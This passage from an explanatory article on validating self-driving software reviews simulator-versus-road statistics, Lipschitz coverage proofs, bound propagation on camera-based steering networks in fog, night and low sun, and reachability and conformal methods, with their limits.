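or 0.88 points. Using a normal distribution with these values, Zhao and colleagues get a probability of 0.83 that the difference is within the tolerance, so the simulator fails the check.

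More simulated runs would hardly help, because the 500 road scenarios contribute about 86% of the variance. Even with unlimited runs, the probability would rise only to 0.85 if the simulated rate stayed at 2.25%. In the example, the assessor doubles the simulated runs and the probability rises to 0.91, but mainly because the simulated rate happens to rise to 2.55%. The developers then improve the simulator, which narrowly passes with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs.

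It is hard to tell whether the simulator has really improved. A gap of 1.15 points is 1.3 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 19% of the time. The original simulator may have been right and the road sample unrepresentative by chance, in which case the developers have made the simulator worse by fitting it to 17 near misses. Zhao and colleagues point out that two rates can also agree when the failures behind them differ. For example, a simulator might produce too many near misses with lorries and too few with cyclists.

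Once the simulator has passed, the assessor runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and finds a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. This interval is precise, but it describes only the simulator. To estimate the rate on the road, the conference version of the paper extends the interval by the tolerance of two percentage points on each side, which gives 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give 1.8% to 5.0%, so in this example the simulated runs add nothing to what the assessor already knew about the road. A smaller tolerance would make them useful, but the assessor would need more road scenarios to justify it.

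### Why the check is weak for rare failures

Near misses occur in 3.4% of scenarios, which is often enough to compare the simulator with the road. But if the car crashes in only one in 100,000 road scenarios, a sample of 500 has a 99.5% chance of containing no crash. A simulator in which the car can never crash would match that crash-free sample perfectly, and the formula for the standard error would give zero, as if the agreement were certain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation breaks down in this case.

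A tolerance of two percentage points is also meaningless here, because it is 2,000 times the crash rate. To measure the road rate to within 20%, the assessor would need about 96 crashes, or 9.6 million road scenarios. That much driving would measure this car's crash rate without the simulator. The check could still be worth the effort if the simulator were then used for many later versions of the software, but the assessor would again be assuming that it was accurate for each new version.

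Assessors can compare simulated near misses with real ones and hope that any agreement extends to crashes. They can also examine parts of the simulator, such as whether simulated tyres grip wet asphalt as real ones do. Zhao and colleagues expect trust in a simulator to depend on this kind of evidence and on how well the simulator was developed. They leave the mathematics of combining this evidence with test results to future work.

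Finding faults requires much less of a simulator. When Autoware got stuck at the simulated roundabout, its developers could look for the cause in the software, and a false alarm would only have wasted some of their time. A missed hazard is far more serious, because nobody looks for a failure that the simulator did not produce.

### Comparisons of simulated and physical tests

Many studies examine the gap between simulation and reality, but few cover enough of it to establish how far a simulated pass can be trusted. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Weissl, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. It distinguishes four kinds of measurement: how well simulated sensor data match real data, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. Only 61 of the studies, about a quarter, report more than one kind.

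A mismatch between simulation and reality in one respect need not change the test result. Simulated images may look artificial to a person without affecting the car's braking, while a small error in tyre grip could turn a near miss into a crash. Measuring only the images doesn't show whether a mismatch changes the result. Weissl cautions that even the 61 broader studies do not establish that a particular mismatch caused a different test result.

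*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) describes tests of a modular and an end-to-end driving system on a small vehicle with a real camera and lidar. Both systems were tested in four settings: software alone, a real vehicle combined with simulation, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real driving. The first two settings simplified important aspects of sensing and motion. The mixed setting made the sensor data more realistic while keeping the test safe and controlled.

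That is encouraging for arrangements like the one at Mcity, where a real car drives among virtual ones and nobody is in danger. But the small vehicle drove indoors, without rain, low sun or motorway speeds. Mixed-reality tests also run no faster than real time and need a track for each car, so they lack the speed that made simulation attractive as a replacement for hundreds of millions of road miles.

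## Proofs that cover a range of situations

A simulated run tests one combination of speed and distance. It also covers nearby combinations if an engineer can prove a limit on how quickly the outcome changes as speed and distance vary.

Suppose that in a test run a car closes on a slower one, brakes, and leaves a gap of 2 m, and that the engineer has proved this gap changes by at most 0.5 m for each 1 km/h change in the approaching car's speed. If that speed is up to 4 km/h higher or lower, the gap shrinks by at most 2 m, so at worst the cars just touch. One run covers a band 8 km/h wide. Runs at 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 km/h cover every speed from 0 to 40 km/h, provided each leaves a gap of at least 2 m.

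Mathematicians call a quantity with such a limit Lipschitz continuous, and the limit (here 0.5) its Lipschitz constant. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give the general rule. Let m be the smallest safety margin in any test, L the Lipschitz constant, and ϱ the largest distance from any situation to the nearest test. The system is safe everywhere in the range if

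m − Lϱ ≥ 0.

In the example, this is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, which just passes. If the system is deterministic, the conclusion is certain, with no remaining failure rate.

For a simple enough car, an engineer can derive the constant from physics. Suppose the ego car always reacts in half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the slower car ahead holds 12 km/h. The ego car uses up tΔv + Δv²/2b of the gap, where t is the reaction time, Δv the difference in speed and b the deceleration. This distance grows by t + Δv/b metres for each extra m/s of ego speed. The rate is 1.8 m per m/s, or 0.5 m per km/h, at an ego speed of 40 km/h, and it is smaller at lower speeds.

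### The count with twelve parameters

If a scenario has twelve parameters and each needs five values, the tester needs 5¹² runs, about 244 million. A thousand simulators, each doing one run per second, would finish in three days.

This count depends on the norm, which is how the engineer measures the distance between two situations. The 244 million figure uses the maximum norm, in which the distance is the largest change in any single parameter. The limit of 0.5 m must then hold even when all twelve parameters change together in the worst possible way. A weaker proof requires a finer grid. In the table, each parameter has a range of 40 units, like the speed in the example.

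| What the engineer has proved | Values per parameter | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 m per unit in the maximum norm | 5 | 244 million |
| At most 0.5 m per unit of straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 18 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| At most 0.5 m per unit of each parameter, and the effects can add up | 60 | 2.2 × 10²¹ |

With the Euclidean norm, which Samari and colleagues use, the thousand simulators would need about 37,000 years. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters under any norm.

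A developer could settle for a proof that covers only part of the range. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) measures coverage as the verified share of the scenario space's volume. This share also shrinks quickly as parameters are added. A proof that covers 90% of the range of each of twelve parameters covers only 0.9¹², or about 28%, of the volume.

### Why the constant is hard to get

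The figure of 0.5 m per km/h came from a formula for reaction and braking. To cover a whole vehicle in traffic, the formula would also have to describe the camera, the driving software and everyone else on the road.

Tests cannot supply the constant instead. If two runs 1 km/h apart differ by 0.3 m, the constant is at least 0.3 m per km/h, but the gap may change much faster somewhere between the tested speeds. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that incomplete samples can give a lower bound on the constant but not the upper bound that the proof needs.

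A finite constant may also not exist. In one set of merges, Apollo waited when the car ahead was 85 m away and caused a crash when it was 90 m away. Somewhere between those distances the decision switched abruptly, and no finite constant covers a jump. Physical contact also causes jumps. For example, a cyclist may ride on if the car misses them by a centimetre but fall if it touches them. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) proves a similar coverage result for models of smooth motion, and notes that a wall falls outside it "by not being Lipschitz at all".

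An engineer who can read the software has more evidence than test results alone. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes analysing source code to check the hypotheses on which complete test suites depend. In a neural network, most of what an engineer can read is the weights, the numbers it acquired in training.

### Bound propagation

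A neural network calculates in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, then adds up the products and a constant. In the networks considered here, it then replaces a negative result with zero. Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs instead of a single input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible result. The range for the last layer contains every output the network can produce from those inputs.

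An invented two-neuron network shows how this works. Its input s is fog strength, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). Neuron A outputs s. Neuron B outputs 2s − 1, or zero where that is negative. The steering error is A − B. In clear air it is 0, and in full fog it is 1 − 1 = 0, so a tester who tries only these two conditions finds nothing wrong. At half strength, A is 0.5 and B is 0, so the error is 0.5.

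The simplest calculation uses only the ranges of A and B, which both lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds the error between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too wide, because it doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same s. A method called CROWN accounts for this dependence by bounding each neuron between straight lines in s. Neuron B lies between 0 and s, so the error A − B also lies between 0 and s, and therefore between 0 and 1.

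The engineer can then split the range in half. Below 0.5, B is zero and the error is s. Above 0.5, B is 2s − 1 and the error is 1 − s. In both halves the error lies between 0 and 0.5, which is the true range. In general, the calculated range is never narrower than the true one, but it can be wider, so the method may fail to certify a safe network.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied bound propagation to networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They used two roads in CARLA, a highway loop and a 1.42-mile lap of an arterial road. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks only steer, while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph. All four networks are small, with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, because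 the proof takes more computation as the network grows.

At each of many positions along the road, Ghalan and colleagues captured a clear image and one in, say, full fog. They then defined every strength in between as a blend:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

Each x is a list of pixel values. The blend reduces thousands of pixels to one unknown number, s, which keeps the bounds tight. If every pixel varied separately, as is more usual, a range wide enough to include a night scene would also include images that no camera could produce. At each position, the range of s was cut into 16 pieces, and CROWN bounded each piece.

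They also needed a limit on the steering error. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m (2.19 ft) on each side. A constant steering error Δδ, in radians, moves the car sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

after T seconds, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles, here 3.005 m. Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds. It represents how long an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane because of it, and they fitted it to the highway laps on which the car began to leave its lane. Setting y to 0.668 m gives a tolerance of 0.84 degrees.

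At each position on the lap, they take the difference between the network's steering on the blended image and on the clear one. They then average these differences over the whole lap and compare the result with this tolerance. The strength can differ from one position to the next, and the proof must show that the average stays within the tolerance for every possible combination. The arterial has 133 positions, so even ten strengths at each would make 10¹³³ combinations. The calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), about as long as driving one test case in the simulator.

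The table compares the proofs with the drives, which took place at full strength.

| Training | Condition | Highway | Arterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, refused |
| Clear only | Night | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Clear only | Low sun | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Mixed | Fog | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, refused |
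| Mixed | Night | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, refused |
| Mixed | Low sun | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |

The proof and the drive agreed in ten of the twelve cases, and no network left its lane in a condition for which it had a certificate.

### Trouble at intermediate strengths

The main result concerns the clear-trained network on the arterial. Each figure is an average steering error divided by the tolerance, so anything above 1 fails.

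| Condition | At full strength | At the worst single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at 41% of full strength |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at 60% of full strength |

An assessor who checked only the full-strength images would have certified the network for both conditions. The network failed the check over all strengths in both conditions, and the car left its lane on every lap in each.

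Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to the peaks at intermediate strengths, but the car left its lane at full strength, where the average error was well within the tolerance. A peak at 41% fog can't explain a failure in 100% fog. The refusals were correct, though perhaps for the wrong reason. The explanation of the clear-trained network's low-sun failure on the highway seems to have the same problem. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so the failures there are predictions, and Ghalan and colleagues call this part of their evidence preliminary.

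The averaging may be the cause. If the steering error were ten times the tolerance at five positions in a row, or about eight seconds of driving, the car would leave its lane in 0.6 seconds by the formula above. Yet these five positions would add only 0.38 times the tolerance to an average over 133 positions, and errors to the left on one stretch can cancel errors to the right on another. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because a limit on the single worst image rejected networks that drove cleanly. An average over a few seconds might have been a better compromise.

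Both disagreements in the table involve the mixed-trained network on the arterial. It drove cleanly in fog and at night but got no certificate for either. No single strength of either condition pushes its average error beyond the tolerance, but Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of changing strength along the road that push it to 1.179 in fog and to 1.210 in the opposite direction at night. The network really makes these errors on the blended images, so no valid proof over this set could have certified it. The simulator applies the same fog everywhere, so no lap could have produced such a pattern. Real fog is patchy, and street lamps leave dark stretches between them, but it is very unlikely that every patch along a road would push the steering the same way.

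A certificate is also a poor measure of how well the car drove. The mixed-trained network was certified for low sun, yet in those conditions it strayed up to 2.19 ft on the arterial, which is the entire allowance. It was not certified for night, when it strayed only 1.00 ft. The tolerance allows the full 2.19 ft for the effect of the weather, although the same network had already strayed 1.30 ft in clear conditions.

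### How far the certificates reach

Blending a clear image with a foggy one does not accurately simulate thinner fog. Suppose full fog leaves 25% of the contrast at 20 m. It then leaves about 6% at 40 m, because every further 20 m removes the same fraction of the remaining contrast. Fog of half the density would leave 50% at 20 m and 25% at 40 m, but a half-strength blend leaves about 63% and 53%. At 40 m, the blend therefore shows lane markings with about twice the contrast they would have in real fog of half the density. A half-strength night image is even stranger, because it combines daylight with faint headlight beams.

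Small differences between images can matter to a network. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a mathematical model of fog that matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog, so they dropped the model. Their method cannot handle rain, because the simulator draws it partly at random and two images therefore cannot define the range.

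The verdicts on the arterial are highly sensitive to the fitted constant T. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of T, so using 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85 would bring the fog peak of 1.01 within tolerance. At 1.5 seconds, roughly the time a surprised driver takes to react, the tolerance would be 52% larger. The two patterns that prevented the mixed-trained network from earning its certificates would then reach only about 0.8, although the low-sun peak would still fail at 1.23. On the highway, every verdict stays the same at 1.5 seconds.

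Higher speed also reduces the tolerance. At 40 mph it would fall to a quarter of its value, or 0.21 degrees, if T did not change. The certificates also cover only steering, not whether the car would brake for somebody standing in the fog.

Ghalan and colleagues succeeded on the highway but not on the arterial. They trained sixteen more mixed-condition networks for the arterial and drove them for 83 laps under a stricter limit, but none passed. After ruling out network size and image resolution, they attribute the difference to the road, which has tighter corners. A developer adding a road therefore has to capture new images and repeat the proof, and may also need a new network.

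### Following the car through time

The images in these proofs come from fixed positions. Once a car drifts, its camera records a different image, which affects the next steering command. Reachability analysis accounts for this feedback loop. The engineer starts with a small box of possible positions and speeds, bounds the commands the network can give anywhere in the box, and calculates a new box that contains every state the car can reach one step later. If no box includes a crash before the end of the manoeuvre, the car is safe from every starting state in the first box. But each step can add states that the car can't actually reach, so the boxes tend to grow until they include a crash that would never happen in a real run.

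These proofs usually assume that the equations of motion are correct and that the network receives the exact state rather than camera images. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for producing them. In one problem, a network controls a car whose lead car suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, and the slowest took 3.2 seconds. The starting box was narrow, with each car's speed known to within 0.2 m/s. Covering a range of 20 m/s for both cars would take 10,000 such boxes, or about nine hours with the slowest tool if every box were equally easy. That is practical, but it covers only one way for the lead car to slow down.

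The largest system any of the tools verified was a small drone with twelve state variables. One tool took 33 seconds, another took 58 minutes, and a third succeeded only after its developers made the starting ranges a hundred times narrower. No network in the comparison had more than a thousand neurons. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability the central obstacle. Their new tool solved ten of twelve such problems but not the drone.

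*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), by the same three researchers, adds a camera to the control loop. A car has to stop before a stationary obstacle. Its state has only two variables, a distance of up to 60 m and a speed of up to 30 m/s, and the researchers divide the range of possible states into 10,000 cells. A second network replaces the camera and generates 32-by-32-pixel images.

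| Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method left 38% of the greyscale cells undecided. Most of the crashes are not the network's fault, because by a rough calculation about 3,300 cells contain a state from which even full braking could not stop the car in time. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that a complete answer for the colour version would take 3,600 GPU-hours.

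These guarantees hold for the generated images, but nobody has proved that a real camera's images stay within what the generator can produce. In the colour version, the height of the sun is the only condition that varies. A larger network of a more modern type estimated the distance more than twice as accurately, but in ten GPU-hours the tool could prove only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the simpler network. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that makes the car easier to certify.

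### Guarantees that allow some failures

Engineers can avoid the exponential growth by accepting a small probability of failure. In the scenario approach, which Samari and colleagues also describe, they draw situations at random and fit a safety argument to them. The argument is often a barrier certificate, a function that is low wherever the system starts, high wherever it is unsafe, and never rises as the system moves. A system that starts low can then never reach the unsafe states. The number of samples needed is

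N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + k + 1),

where ε is the share of situations in which the argument may fail, β is the risk that the sample was misleading, and k is the number of adjustable values in the function. With ε = 0.001, β = 10⁻¹⁰ and k = 10, about 68,000 samples are enough. The number of parameters that describe the situation does not appear in the formula, so a scenario with a hundred parameters needs no more samples than one with twelve, as long as k stays the same.

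The samples have to be independent and come from the distribution the system will meet in use, so this method also depends on the operational profile. The argument may also fail in one situation in a thousand, without indicating which one. Reducing this to one in 100 million would take 6.8 billion samples. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the approach to learned controllers and recommends it for systems with many dimensions, but acknowledges the small chance of violation.

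In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and Wu (2026) drop the assumption that the engineer knows the equations of motion. They predict each next state from data and use conformal prediction to add a margin based on past prediction errors. If the margin is the 990th smallest of 999 recorded errors, the next error has at least a 99% chance of staying within it, provided it comes from the same source as the others. Reachability analysis then checks whether the system stays safe within these margins. The guarantee weakens with every step. If each margin has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all margins hold over twenty steps may be as low as 80%. Ma and colleagues therefore train their controllers to stay provably safe for as many steps as possible. They tested the controllers in seven settings, including lane following and drone control, but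 none as complex as city traffic.

A conformal region may also contain most outcomes and still miss an unlikely group far from the rest, as *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out. For example, if a car stops safely behind the obstacle in 999 runs out of 1,000 and swerves onto the pavement in the other, a correct 99% region need not include the pavement.
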